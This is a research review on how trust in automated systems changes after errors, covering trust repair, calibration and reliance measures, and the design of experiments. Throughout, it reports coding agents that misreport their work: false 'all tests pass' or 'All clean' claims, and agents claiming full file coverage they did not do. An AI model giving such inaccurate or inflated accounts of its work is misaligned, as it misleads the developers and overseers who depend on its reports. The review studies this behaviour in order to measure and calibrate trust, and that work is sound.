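# Single-session and longitudinal studies of trust after machine errors

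## What a study of trust after a machine error measures and when

Researchers who study trust after machine errors examine how people's trust in an automated system changes after it makes a mistake, what can restore that trust, and whether people then use the system sensibly. The field grew out of work on autopilots and industrial controllers, and now includes robots, self-driving cars and assistants that run on large language models (AI systems that produce text and code). Researchers usually run experiments in which they stage an error, have the machine apologise or explain, and ask participants how much they trust it. Most of these experiments last less than an hour, and the participants never use the system again.

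In a case that unfolds more slowly, a developer asks a coding agent on a Monday to repair a payment module. The agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself. When it finishes, it reports that all tests pass. The developer merges the change without running the tests, gives the agent a high rating and assigns it two more jobs that week. The next Monday, a colleague runs the tests and several fail, as they would have a week earlier.

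The case is invented, but errors like it are common. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one session, the agent kept only the line of a code checker's output that gave the number of files checked, then reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error.

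### Trust, reliance, satisfaction and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that a machine will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. Later work on trust repair has adopted this definition. The developer's trust on the first Monday was a state of mind. Reliance is what a person does, such as accepting an output, delegating a task or skipping a check, so merging the change unchecked was reliance.

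Trust and reliance often move together, but Lee and See distinguish them because workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. A developer with a deadline in an hour may merge the work of an agent they distrust. Another may trust the agent but still run the tests because company policy requires it. Someone with only the merge records could not tell whether either developer trusted the agent.

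The high rating measured satisfaction, which is how pleased a person is with an answer, an interaction or the system. It was sincere but gave no evidence about the tests. Satisfaction also affects measures meant to capture something else. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluated an AI system for literature reviews and found that participants who expected to save more time also tended to trust unchecked output more (a modest correlation of 0.30). They had no actual savings to report, because none of them had completed a review in the session. The paper treats their answers about time savings as partly a sign of a general liking for AI help.

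Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and the machine's actual reliability. Unlike with the other quantities, questioning the developer is not enough to measure it, because it also depends on how reliable the agent is. A good match on average can hide poor judgement. Suppose 63% of an agent's reports are sound, roughly the share in which Yang and colleagues found no unfaithful claim, and a developer accepts 63% of them at random. The acceptance rate matches the agent's reliability exactly, yet the developer accepts bad reports as often as good ones. Discrimination, the difference between how often a person accepts the machine's correct outputs and how often they accept its wrong ones, is zero in this example.

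The agent made its error on the first Monday, but the developer's trust did not fall until the second, when ground-truth feedback arrived. Ground-truth feedback is information from outside the machine about whether its output was right. In the week between, the developer's trust may well have risen because the agent seemed to have succeeded. A trust violation is an event, here a machine error, that falls short of what the person expected and lowers trust, so an error that nobody notices does not count as one. Laboratory studies usually provide ground-truth feedback within seconds of the error, but at work it can arrive late or never.

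### The parts of a trust-repair experiment

Trust repair is anything said or done after a violation to restore trust. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes the four verbal forms that researchers test most: an apology expresses regret, a denial shifts the blame elsewhere, an explanation gives the reason for the failure, and a promise commits the machine to doing better. Correct performance after the error can also repair trust. To test a repair, an experiment needs a baseline, an error, a response by the machine, a measurement, and a comparison group that gets no repair.

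The baseline is a measure of trust before anything goes wrong. Many experiments lack one. Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, compared a sample of repair studies and found that most measured trust only after the repair. Such studies can be used to rank repairs, but not to tell whether any of them restored trust to its earlier level. The timing of the baseline also matters, because before first contact an answer mostly reflects what the person thinks of machines in general. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, a 2025 experiment with robots on construction-style tasks, therefore measured trust at the outset and again after the robot had succeeded once, before the scripted failure. It then measured trust after the failure, after an apology and after a short period of reflection.

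The error has to be visible and carry a penalty, at least within the task. In Esterwood's warehouse simulation, a participant and a virtual robot process ten boxes together. The robot picks a box, and the participant checks its serial number against a display. A violation occurs when the robot presents the wrong box, which wastes time on a visible clock and reduces the points the pair can still earn.

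Researchers measure trust after the machine has responded to its error, using questionnaires, behaviour or both. How long after the error and the repair they measure it is a design choice, though they do not always treat it as one in their reports. Pak and Rovira found that these intervals varied between studies, so two experiments on apologies may have measured the effect at different times after the apology.

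The comparison group sees the same error but gets no repair. Without this group, the experimenter cannot separate the effect of the repair from recovery that would have happened anyway, as annoyance fades or the machine goes back to working properly. Suppose trust on a seven-point scale is 5.5 before the error, 3.5 after it and 4.6 after an apology, a recovery of 1.1 points. If trust in a group that heard no apology rose from 3.5 to 4.3 over the same period, the apology added 0.3 points.

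Studies that ask which repair is better can easily leave out a no-repair condition. *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology* (2026) describes an online box-sorting experiment in which every participant sees an error and then receives either a generic or a humorous apology. This design can show whether humour helps an apology, but not whether either apology is better than silence. Neither may be, since a meta-analysis of 22 robot studies that did include a no-repair condition found only a small overall benefit from repair, as Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*.

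### Designs from a few minutes to many months

In the shortest design, participants read a vignette or watch a video of a machine failing, then rate the machine. Researchers can compare many trust repairs this way at low cost, and every participant sees the same error. One study of self-driving cars that Pak and Rovira discuss tested ten repairs. The ratings measure a spectator's opinion rather than reliance, because participants haven't delegated any task to the machine. Spectators also have attention to spare. Pak and Rovira therefore expect explanations, which take effort to follow, to seem more effective in these studies than they would be with a busy operator.

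Studies with many trials in one sitting also measure behaviour. The participant works with the machine, accepts or rejects its outputs, and may meet several errors. This can reveal patterns that would not appear after a single error. For example, in one of Esterwood's experiments with three violations, repairs made a significant difference to trust only after the second. Repeated trials can also show learning. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants completed a series of trials with helpful or unhelpful assistants, and among those who received feedback, reliance on unhelpful hints fell from 29% to 4%. Both this design and the vignette are single-session studies, meaning that the error, any repair and all measures fall within one sitting. Such a study cannot show what the participant would do the next day, however many trials it includes.

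A longitudinal study measures the same people on several occasions separated by hours, days or longer. The smallest is an experiment with several sessions over a few days. If the researchers measure trust at the end of the first session and again at the start of the second, before the machine has produced anything new, any change reflects the time between sessions. A few days are enough to see whether a trust repair lasts overnight and through a return to ordinary life, but hardly long enough for people to form a habit of checking the machine's work or not checking it.

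Panels follow the same people for weeks or months with repeated questionnaires, tasks or both. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes controlled studies of chatbot users that ran for three to twelve weeks. The outcomes it lists include loneliness, intimacy and psychological dependence but not trust after an error, so these studies show that the format is workable but not how errors affect trust. Panels can trace slow change and habit, but they lose participants between the first and last measurement. This attrition is a particular problem for studies of trust because users who have lost trust have a good reason to leave. Those who stay know they are being observed and may behave differently as a result.

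Asking people once to look back over months of use is different from measuring their trust repeatedly during those months. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people once, in the winter of 2024–25, about false but plausible outputs from ChatGPT. Of those who used such systems, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a minor fall and 31% a significant loss. With no earlier measurement, these figures are based on people's recollections of change. Some of the reported loss apparently happened during the survey itself, when a few respondents who had not known about such errors read the example it contained.

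Usage logs can cover the longest periods. They are one source for field studies, which examine people using a system for their own purposes at work or in daily life. Yang and colleagues used logs to trace what happened after developers challenged a false report. A language model, with human review, labelled 40.28% of the users' messages in those exchanges as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% in a comparison sample from other sessions. But the analysis included only exchanges in which a user had caught the error and objected. Had the first Monday's session been in the data, it would have looked like a success. Logs also don't record attitudes directly, and no one randomly assigned the users to repair or silence. Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies keep most logs private.

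### More trials, more time or more at stake

A "longer" study can have more trials, more elapsed time or more real consequences, so these designs can't be placed on a single scale. A participant who judges 300 outputs in fifty minutes has many trials but very little elapsed time. Someone who watches one video and answers the same questions six months later has a long elapsed time but only one trial. A nurse on a first shift with a new alarm system has had few trials and little elapsed time, but an error could still lead to a patient's death.

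Trials and elapsed time affect trust differently. Trials provide evidence of how reliable the machine is. As time passes, memory and anger fade, and outside influences such as a colleague's story or a software update can affect trust. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar distinction in safety monitoring, where ten mentions of distress in one conversation may mean something very different from ten spread over ten weekly conversations, even if the amount of text is the same. If a month-long study finds that trust recovered while people kept using the machine, it cannot show whether sixty correct outputs or thirty days restored that trust.

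The consequences of an error affect how much it matters and how much checking is worth. One respondent in Ryser and colleagues' study put trust at 100% "if it's ok to be wrong" and at 70–80% where the answer had to be correct. Losing a point in a warehouse simulation is closer to the first case, and adding sessions would not change that. A three-month panel in which nothing depends on the answers has the same weakness as a ten-minute study.

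### Whether the difference lasts, and whether it is an improvement

A study might find that, ten minutes after a machine error, people who heard an apology report more trust than people who did not. That result alone doesn't show whether the difference lasts, or whether the apology helped people judge when to rely on the machine.

The effect of a trust repair may not last. Drawing on persuasion research, Pak and Rovira predict that an apology, which carries feeling and little information, will have a short-lived effect, while an explanation that the person has understood will have a lasting one. They apply this to a 2015 experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner with a robot guide in a simulated evacuation. Apologies and promises failed when the robot gave them straight after its error and succeeded when it gave them later. Since the measurement came at the end, soon after the late messages,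 the early ones may have worked and then worn off within the session. The result also fits the simpler idea that a message helps most when it comes just before a decision, and Pak and Rovira call their readings of individual studies highly speculative. An experiment that fixed the moment of the repair and varied only the delay before measurement could distinguish between the two explanations.

A rise in trust is good only if the machine's capabilities justify it. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and connect it with misuse. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its crew did not intervene when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust can lead to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Pak and Rovira therefore say the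 aim of trust repair is accurate calibration, and de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, pair repair with "dampening", the deliberate lowering of trust that is too high.

There is a strong case for dampening trust in current coding agents to some degree. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file-review tasks and found that in 67.9% of runs the agent did not open every file it had been asked to review. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap. A developer who catches one such report has good reason to trust the next one less. If the agent then apologises, goes on reporting as before, and wins the trust back, the repair will count as a success on a standard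 questionnaire, even though the developer is worse off than before the apology.

In the 2025 robot experiment, participants felt better about the interaction after the robot's expressive apology, but their beliefs about its reliability only partly recovered. This usually counts as an incomplete repair, but it was reasonable for participants to hold back until they had evidence that the robot would do better next time, which an apology does not provide.

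Better judgement about when to trust a machine may not change a person's average trust. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the record of their work. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, and the record contradicted none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. A developer who verified every claim of success and accepted the 21 admissions without checking would not have been misled. Asked about overall trust, that developer might still have given the same middling answer as someone who decided which reports to trust by tossing a coin.

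## Choosing measures that separate satisfaction from calibrated reliance

Suppose an agent delivers 100 reports on finished jobs, 80 correct and 20 wrong, and two users each review all of them. User A accepts 56 of the correct reports and 14 of the wrong ones. User B accepts 68 of the correct reports and 2 of the wrong ones.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports accepted | 56 of 80 (70%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
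| Wrong reports accepted | 14 of 20 (70%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| All reports accepted | 70% | 70% |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.75 |

Discrimination, in the last row, is one acceptance rate minus the other:

$$D = \frac{\text{correct outputs accepted}}{\text{all correct outputs}} - \frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{all wrong outputs}}$$

User A does no better than someone who picks 70 reports at random. User B rejects 18 of the 20 wrong reports but also rejects 12 correct ones.

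A and B both accept 70% of the agent's reports, so the acceptance rate alone can't distinguish them. With this agent, a 70% acceptance rate is compatible with any discrimination from −0.375 (the user accepts all 20 wrong reports and 50 correct ones) to 0.875 (the user accepts 70 correct reports and no wrong ones). A satisfaction score doesn't help either, because A has no reason to be less pleased than B until somebody discovers the errors, and both may give the agent 6 out of 7.

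### Satisfaction and the intention to return

A satisfaction rating is the right measure of whether people liked using a system, but people also respond to presentation. In *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026), participants worked through hiring, financial and legal tasks with a chatbot. Structure, clarity and tone affected how reliable its answers seemed, even when the content was correct. One participant preferred bullet lists to running text.

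Researchers often also ask participants whether they would use the system again. This question doesn't cover how they would use it, though it sounds closer to behaviour. A developer who has caught an agent making a false report may be willing to keep using it but run every test personally from then on.

Intentions are also much easier to predict from questionnaires than behaviour is. In two of the four experiments in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), participants read a description of an AI system, rated their trust in it and said whether they would follow its recommendations. Statistical models that included the trust score explained more than 70% of the variance in those intentions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between self-reported reliance and actually following the AI's advice, which corresponds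 to about 18% of the variance. The two studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but one would expect a gap in this direction because ratings that a person gives minutes apart share a mood and a style of answering.

### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is the 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate seven statements of trust ("I am confident in the system") and five of distrust ("The system is deceptive") from 1 to 7. Many researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all twelve into one score.

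Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested that practice with 1,485 people, who watched videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car behaving well or badly. A model with a single trust dimension fitted their answers poorly. Separating trust and distrust improved the fit, though one fit statistic still missed the researchers' cut-off. The trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, weaker than the correlation of about −0.95 that Jian and colleagues had found. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report the two scores separately and never combine them into a total.

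The difference matters after an error, because a person can trust and distrust the same machine for different tasks. For example, someone might trust a chatbot to write poems but double-check every reference it supplies. If they mark 6 on all the trust items and 6 on all the distrust items, their total is 4.3, close to the 4.0 of a newcomer with no opinion who marks the midpoint throughout.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also found two dimensions, but it warns that the distrust items may group together only because they are negatively worded, and it keeps the total score. Study designers don't need to settle this dispute if they give all twelve items and report separate trust and distrust scores, because readers can calculate the total from those.

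Twelve items are too many to repeat after every error, so the same paper proposes a three-item form covering people's confidence in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. The short form separated well-behaved from badly behaved systems about as well as the full scale did, including when the fault lay in the system's integrity rather than its performance. But all three are trust items, so the form gives no distrust score. I would not use it alone to study an agent that misreports its work, because suspicion of deception is a large part of the error's lasting effect.

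Participants in both validation projects only read about or watched the systems, and the contrasts were very large. In Scharowski and colleagues' videos, mean trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one. A scale that detects a difference of that size may still fail to detect the few tenths of a point that an apology adds. Researchers seldom test the single items they write themselves, and other studies seldom reuse them. Repeated use also raises the question of whether items keep their meaning over time, which is a matter for longitudinal analysis.

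### Ratings after each trial and the signed gap

A single rating after each trial can track the effect of an error more closely than a questionnaire at the end. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in Britain to judge 15 AI assessments of skin lesions in a session of about 34 minutes. After each case, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. They also completed a 30-item trust questionnaire before and after the task. The set of 15 cases a participant saw explained 6.4% of the variance in the trust ratings from the task but only 0.2% in the final questionnaire, which therefore barely reflected what the system had just done.

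Ratings on the three sliders were highly correlated, at 0.93 for trust and trustworthiness, 0.87 for trust and estimated accuracy, and 0.91 for trustworthiness and estimated accuracy. Ventura and colleagues merged trust and trustworthiness and concluded that participants may not reliably distinguish the concepts without guidance. Trust and perceived reliability can be separated in theory, but participants who rated both fifteen times apparently didn't separate them. If a study has room for only one measure, estimated accuracy is the better choice because it can be compared with the machine's actual accuracy. A trust rating of 70 out of 100 has no such benchmark, so researchers can't tell whether it is too high.

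That counterpart gives the simplest measure of calibration, the signed gap:

$$G = \text{estimated reliability} - \text{actual reliability}$$

A user who thinks the agent is right 90% of the time, when it is right 80% of the time, has a gap of +0.10. A positive gap means that the user overestimates the agent. If half of a group overestimates by 0.20 and the other half underestimates by 0.20, the average gap is zero, so a study should also report the average absolute gap.

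Researchers need to define "actual reliability" before collecting data, because with half a dozen benchmarks to choose from, one will probably make participants look well calibrated. Ventura and colleagues compared ratings with several benchmarks, including the system's general accuracy, its accuracy on the cases each participant saw, and its recall (the share of melanomas it flagged). Ratings from the task came closest to the system's accuracy on the cases each participant saw. Questionnaire ratings mostly came closest to recall, though the researchers suspect the matches were partly due to chance.

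A gap of zero between a user's estimate of the agent's accuracy and its actual accuracy doesn't show whether the user can tell when the agent is wrong. If the agent is right 80% of the time and users A and B both estimate 80%, both have a gap of zero, even though only B can tell which answers are wrong.

### CRiDiT, a trust gap that updates during use

The September 2026 testbed by Ding and colleagues computes the signed difference between a user's estimated trust and the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness at every step of a session. The trust estimate depends mainly on whether the user adopts each response (an effective weight of 0.845) and partly on the user's ratings (0.155). The trustworthiness estimate starts at 0.925, the underlying model's score on the general benchmark MMLU, and changes when an observer marks an event as good or bad. When the difference exceeds a threshold of between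 0.06 and 0.08, the system labels the user as over-trusting or under-trusting and displays a warning.

Fifteen people took part, five for each type of task, and produced 144 logged steps. A hidden operator introduced flaws into some responses. In 16 of the 25 cases where the chatbot's score fell, the estimate of the user's trust did not change. The static warnings also had little visible effect. The estimate stayed the same on 21 of the 26 over-trust steps where a warning appeared alone.

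The instrument can't show that people fail to notice when a chatbot gets worse. Every session opened in "under-trust" because the benchmark score was so high. One legal participant had a gap of −0.267 before typing anything. The gap can also close without any change in the user. Corrections narrowed it on all six over-trust steps where the operator used them, because each correction raised the chatbot's score. Participants could also see the numbers on the screen while the software was estimating their trust.

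Ding and colleagues present the work as a demonstration of a design, not a test of cause and effect. One useful lesson they draw is that a system that monitors trust should compare the evidence behind the two estimates, because the difference between two summary numbers loses too much information. Other researchers would do well to copy the time-stamped record of machine events alongside user responses, but to leave out the human score, which combines adoption and ratings into one number and so mixes reliance with trust.

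### Acceptance, and scores that rise without better judgement

Acceptance rate, which some papers call agreement fraction, is how often a person's decision matches the machine's output. Switch fraction is how often people who first disagreed with the machine change their answer to agree with it. Neither measure takes into account whether the advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on human decisions with AI advice and found each measure in eight of them.

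A common remedy is to measure the share of outputs that a person handles properly, accepting correct ones and rejecting wrong ones. This score is 62% for user A and 86% for user B, so it does separate them. But it can also rise when judgement hasn't improved. Suppose A starts accepting 80% of all reports, still at random. A now accepts 64 correct reports and rejects 4 wrong ones, so the score rises to 68%. Someone who accepts every report without reading it scores 80%. Whenever the machine is right more than half the time, anything that makes people more compliant will raise the score.

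Something similar seems to have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that combines several kinds of data. Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ detectably between correct and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the gain as a better ability to distinguish correct from wrong advice, which readers could not have checked without separate rates for each.

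Researchers also use "over-reliance" for fractions with different denominators, so a figure such as "20% over-reliance" means little unless the paper states the denominator. User A accepted 14 wrong reports, which is 70% of the wrong reports, 20% of the accepted reports and 14% of all reports. Raees and Papangelis count changes from a right answer to a wrong one and divide them by all the cases in which the person and the machine initially disagreed.

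Discrimination is hard to estimate because it depends on errors, which are usually scarce. With 80 correct and 20 wrong reports, the standard error of A's score is about 0.11 if the decisions are independent, so a user with no discrimination could score 0.2 by chance. Having 800 correct reports instead of 80 would lower the standard error only to 0.10. An experiment that stages a single error can compare groups, but it can't estimate how well each participant discriminates.

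### When the person answers first

Accepting a correct output doesn't prove that the person relied on it, because they might have reached the same answer alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking for an answer before the advice appears and another one afterwards. They then count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ in correctness, and compute two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures switching to correct advice:

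$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers changed to follow correct advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers that met correct advice}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures holding on to a correct answer:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{correct first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all correct first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

In their experiment, 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the AI. These explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a result at the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was similar without explanations (71.9%) and with them (69.5%). Mean trust on a seven-point scale was also similar, at 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, so the trust questionnaire alone would have missed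 the difference in AI reliance.

The ratios make most sense together. In a task with two possible answers, anyone who gives up a correct answer has switched to the wrong advice, so the rate of switching to wrong advice is 1 − RSR. Subtracting that from RAIR gives discrimination within the disagreements:

$$D_{\text{disagree}} = \text{RAIR} + \text{RSR} - 1$$

Without explanations, participants switched to the AI's advice 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong, a difference of 0.015. These near-equal rates fit better with people mostly sticking to their own answers whatever the AI advised than with Schemmer and colleagues' view that the high self-reliance is a sign people could recognise wrong advice. With explanations the difference is 0.083, which is better but still small.

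Reporting only one ratio can make a mixed result look like a success or a failure. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance, meaning people took more of the good advice, compared with explanations that highlight features of the case. The explanations with examples also led people to take more of the bad advice, lowering relative self-reliance by 1.0 to 24.6% compared with no explanation.

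Asking for a first answer may change the behaviour under study, since Ventura and colleagues note from earlier work that people who commit to an answer before seeing advice tend to over-rely less. It also reduces the usable data, and each participant in the hotel study had only about four usable cases per ratio. When agents carry out whole jobs, there is often no first answer to ask for, as with the developer who delegated the payment module to avoid writing it. The accept-or-reject version of discrimination suits such work better, even though 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review had people decide first.

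For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{WOA} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

Someone who expects a job to take 40 minutes, hears 60 from the machine and settles on 55 has given the advice a weight of 15/20, or 0.75. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review inverts this fraction and gives a formula for relative self-reliance with the same numerator and denominator, so neither formula should be copied from there. The weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. Because it uses absolute values, a person who moved away from the advice, from 40 to 30, would score 0.5, the same as one who moved toward it, from 40 to 50. The measure also does not reflect whether the advice was accurate, so researchers should compare the average weight given to accurate advice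 with the average weight given to inaccurate advice.

### Checking

Whether the user checked the agent's work, by running the tests, opening the cited file or redoing the sum, is often the most informative behaviour to log. Checks also change what acceptance means. If user B ran the tests behind all 100 reports, the discrimination of 0.75 reflects the quality of the tests and doesn't measure B's sense of when to trust the agent. To measure that, the researcher needs to know which reports B accepted unchecked.

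More checking isn't always better. A user who checks 30 well-chosen reports and catches 18 errors has done better than one who checks all 100 and catches the same 18. The useful comparison is again between the share of wrong outputs that the user checked and the share of correct outputs that they checked. The time spent checking also matters.

A log of checks is a poor substitute for a trust questionnaire because people who trust a machine may still have to check it. The log should also distinguish between types of check. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported lower reliance on the AI, while people who used the AI's explanations reported slightly higher reliance. Logging both as "looked at more information" would combine two opposite tendencies. A record that someone opened a file also doesn't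 prove that they read it.

### The case against reliance measures in clinical decision support

The behavioural measures described so far all rest on the assumption that a person either accepts or rejects a machine's output. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that this assumption fits medicine badly. They criticise the habit of judging clinical AI by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task.

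Part of their objection is that clinicians rarely accept or reject an entire recommendation. They may follow one part of a treatment plan and ignore the rest, depending on how urgent the case is. The AI also usually handles only part of the clinician's task. In an experiment, a wrong diagnosis from the machine counts as harmful if the doctor adopts it, but on a ward it might prompt another test or an early follow-up that helps the patient. An experiment shows the AI's prediction at the moment of decision, while hospital software may show it after the doctor has entered the order, when it's useless. Some of the AI's value also never appears in a decision, such as when clinicians use its explanation to justify a choice to colleagues.

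These are good reasons not to treat a reliance score as a measure of clinical benefit, but weaker reasons to stop measuring reliance. The paper is a position paper based on its authors' own projects and earlier literature, and it doesn't test whether studies with broader measures reach better conclusions. It says that trust and reliance metrics should not be abandoned entirely, and accepts that calibration is essential where lives depend on opaque or error-prone systems. Evidence that a system improves conversations with patients, for example, doesn't show whether doctors catch a wrong dose.

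Researchers can meet part of the objection by scoring each claim in an output separately. A treatment plan or an agent's report contains several claims, and a person can accept some and reject others. A claim such as "All tests pass" is either true or false, however useful the rest of the report is. Scoring each claim therefore lets researchers see partial reliance and still measure discrimination. This works less well for outputs with no fixed right answer, such as a draft letter or a list of ideas, where the outcome of the whole task is a better guide. Raees and Papangelis point out that most reliance measures come from classification tasks and may not carry over to generative AI.

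### A minimum set for each question

The table lists the minimum a study needs to answer each question. "Truth" means a record of whether each output was right, taken from a source other than the machine. The researcher needs this record even if the participant never sees it.

| Research question | Minimum set of measures |
|---|---|
| Did people like using the system? | A satisfaction rating |
| Did an error or a repair change people's trust? | The same trust scale before the error, after it and after the repair; separate trust and distrust scores if suspicion matters |
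| Do people overestimate the machine? | Estimated share of correct outputs; actual share on the same tasks; the gap with and without its sign |
| Can people tell correct outputs from wrong ones? | Accept or reject for each output; truth; both acceptance rates and discrimination |
| Does advice improve people's own answers? | First answer, advice, final answer and truth; RAIR and RSR together, or weight of advice on accurate and inaccurate advice |
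| Do people check where it counts? | A log of checks for each output; truth; checking rates for correct and wrong outputs; time spent |
| Will people go on using the system? | Intention to reuse, followed by a record of actual use |
| Does the system help with the whole job? | The outcome of the job; discrimination for those claims that are plainly true or false |

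## Running a single-session experiment on an error and its repair

Suppose a company wants to know whether its coding agent should apologise when a user catches a false report. Comparing past users who got an apology with those who did not could be misleading, because the agent may have apologised mostly for the worst errors or to the angriest users. Researchers can avoid this problem with an experiment, staging the same false report for every participant and randomly choosing who gets an apology. Nothing else differs systematically between the two groups, so if their trust differs by more than chance would produce, the apology caused the difference.

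Single-session experiments are also cheap. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) compared four repairs with no repair. They paid 300 people US$4 each for about 14 minutes, or US$1,200 in total.

A single-session experiment gives researchers this control, but it also requires them to choose everything that happens in the session, from the kind of error to when they measure trust. Several disagreements in the literature probably come from these choices rather than from any difference between people or machines.

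### Three errors in ten boxes

Esterwood and Robert (2023) used one of the more complete designs in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*. They had 400 people do Esterwood's ten-box warehouse task online, with the robot bringing the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth turns. They randomly assigned 80 people to each of five groups. In the first three groups, the robot followed each error with an apology, a promise to do better or a denial ("I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong"), with one type of response per group. In the fourth group it made the same errors and stayed silent, and in the fifth it made no errors. Participants rated their trust six times on a three-item scale during a session of 15 to 25 minutes.

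The silent group is the no-repair comparison, and the no-error group shows how trust would have changed without an error as people got used to the robot.

People rated the robot before the error and again after the message that followed it, and the outcome was the second rating minus the first. This difference combines the damage from the error with any repair from the message, so only a comparison with the group whose robot stayed silent after the error can separate them. An extra rating between the error and the message would confirm that the error had lowered trust, but it would also delay the message and make people report their annoyance before receiving it.

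The stakes are the design's weak point because the robot's errors didn't lower an attentive participant's score. Participants won a point for approving a correct box or rejecting a wrong one, and lost a point only when they misjudged a box. If the pair lost a point for every wrong box, even when the participant caught it, the task would come closer to creating the vulnerability that definitions of trust require.

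How well apologies and denials worked depended on how much participants saw the robot as having a mind. The World Economic Forum (2023) reports that in a companion experiment with 240 people, which also tested explanations, none of the repairs had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after its third mistake.

This may reflect a limit on how often people forgive, but there are two other possible explanations. The errors may have come too close together for trust to recover in between, as Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Robots Say No*. Also, a robot that errs on boxes 3, 6 and 9 never improves, so a promise it makes after box 3 is broken by box 6, and participants are right to end with less trust than they started with. To test forgiveness itself, an experimenter would need groups in which the robot stops failing after the first or second error.

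### Choosing the error

Researchers often classify trust violations by which quality of the machine they call into question. Esterwood and Robert, in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (2022), distinguish failures of ability (the machine does the job badly), integrity (it is dishonest or breaks its word) and benevolence (it works against the person). The same event can be classified differently depending on what people think caused it. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), participants encountered a hazard with a human or robot partner, who then explained either that it had failed to detect the hazard or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting the oversight repaired every aspect of trustworthiness that the researchers measured, while admitting the choice repaired only the partner's perceived ability and left doubts about its benevolence and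 integrity.

One participant may see a false "all tests pass" as a mistake and another may see it as a lie, so experimenters who stage this error should ask participants afterwards how they interpreted it. That interpretation may also affect which repairs are worth testing. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), an online experiment with a robot that repeatedly let its partner down, moral violations did more damage to moral trust, and compensation was the most effective repair. Only one of the 22 studies in the 2022 review had tested compensation.

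A machine may lose trust even when it correctly hands over a job it cannot do, at least if it gives no reason. Mishler (2019), in *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, put 122 students through seven simulated drives in one visit. On the fourth drive, roadworks blocked the lane, and the car either steered round them, asked the driver to take over without explaining why, or failed to notice them. Of the drivers asked to take over, 98% avoided a crash, compared with 38% of those whose car failed to notice the roadworks. Trust fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them, although a follow-up test could not establish that they were equal.

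A denial relies on people doubting what happened, so its success depends heavily on how clear the error is. Esterwood and Robert note in their review that a denial repaired trust in a study with audio vignettes but failed in one with videos, where people could see the fault. Consistent with this, Pareek and colleagues staged unmistakable errors, such as calling an octopus a snake, and denial did worst of all the repairs they tested. But *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that denial worked for a robot in a game.

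A pilot study should check whether people notice the error and whom they blame for it. If they miss it, they may first learn of it from the apology. *When Apologizing to Customers Hurts More Than It Helps* (Jenkins, Steffel and Fombelle, 2026) also found this danger among customers of a food-delivery firm.

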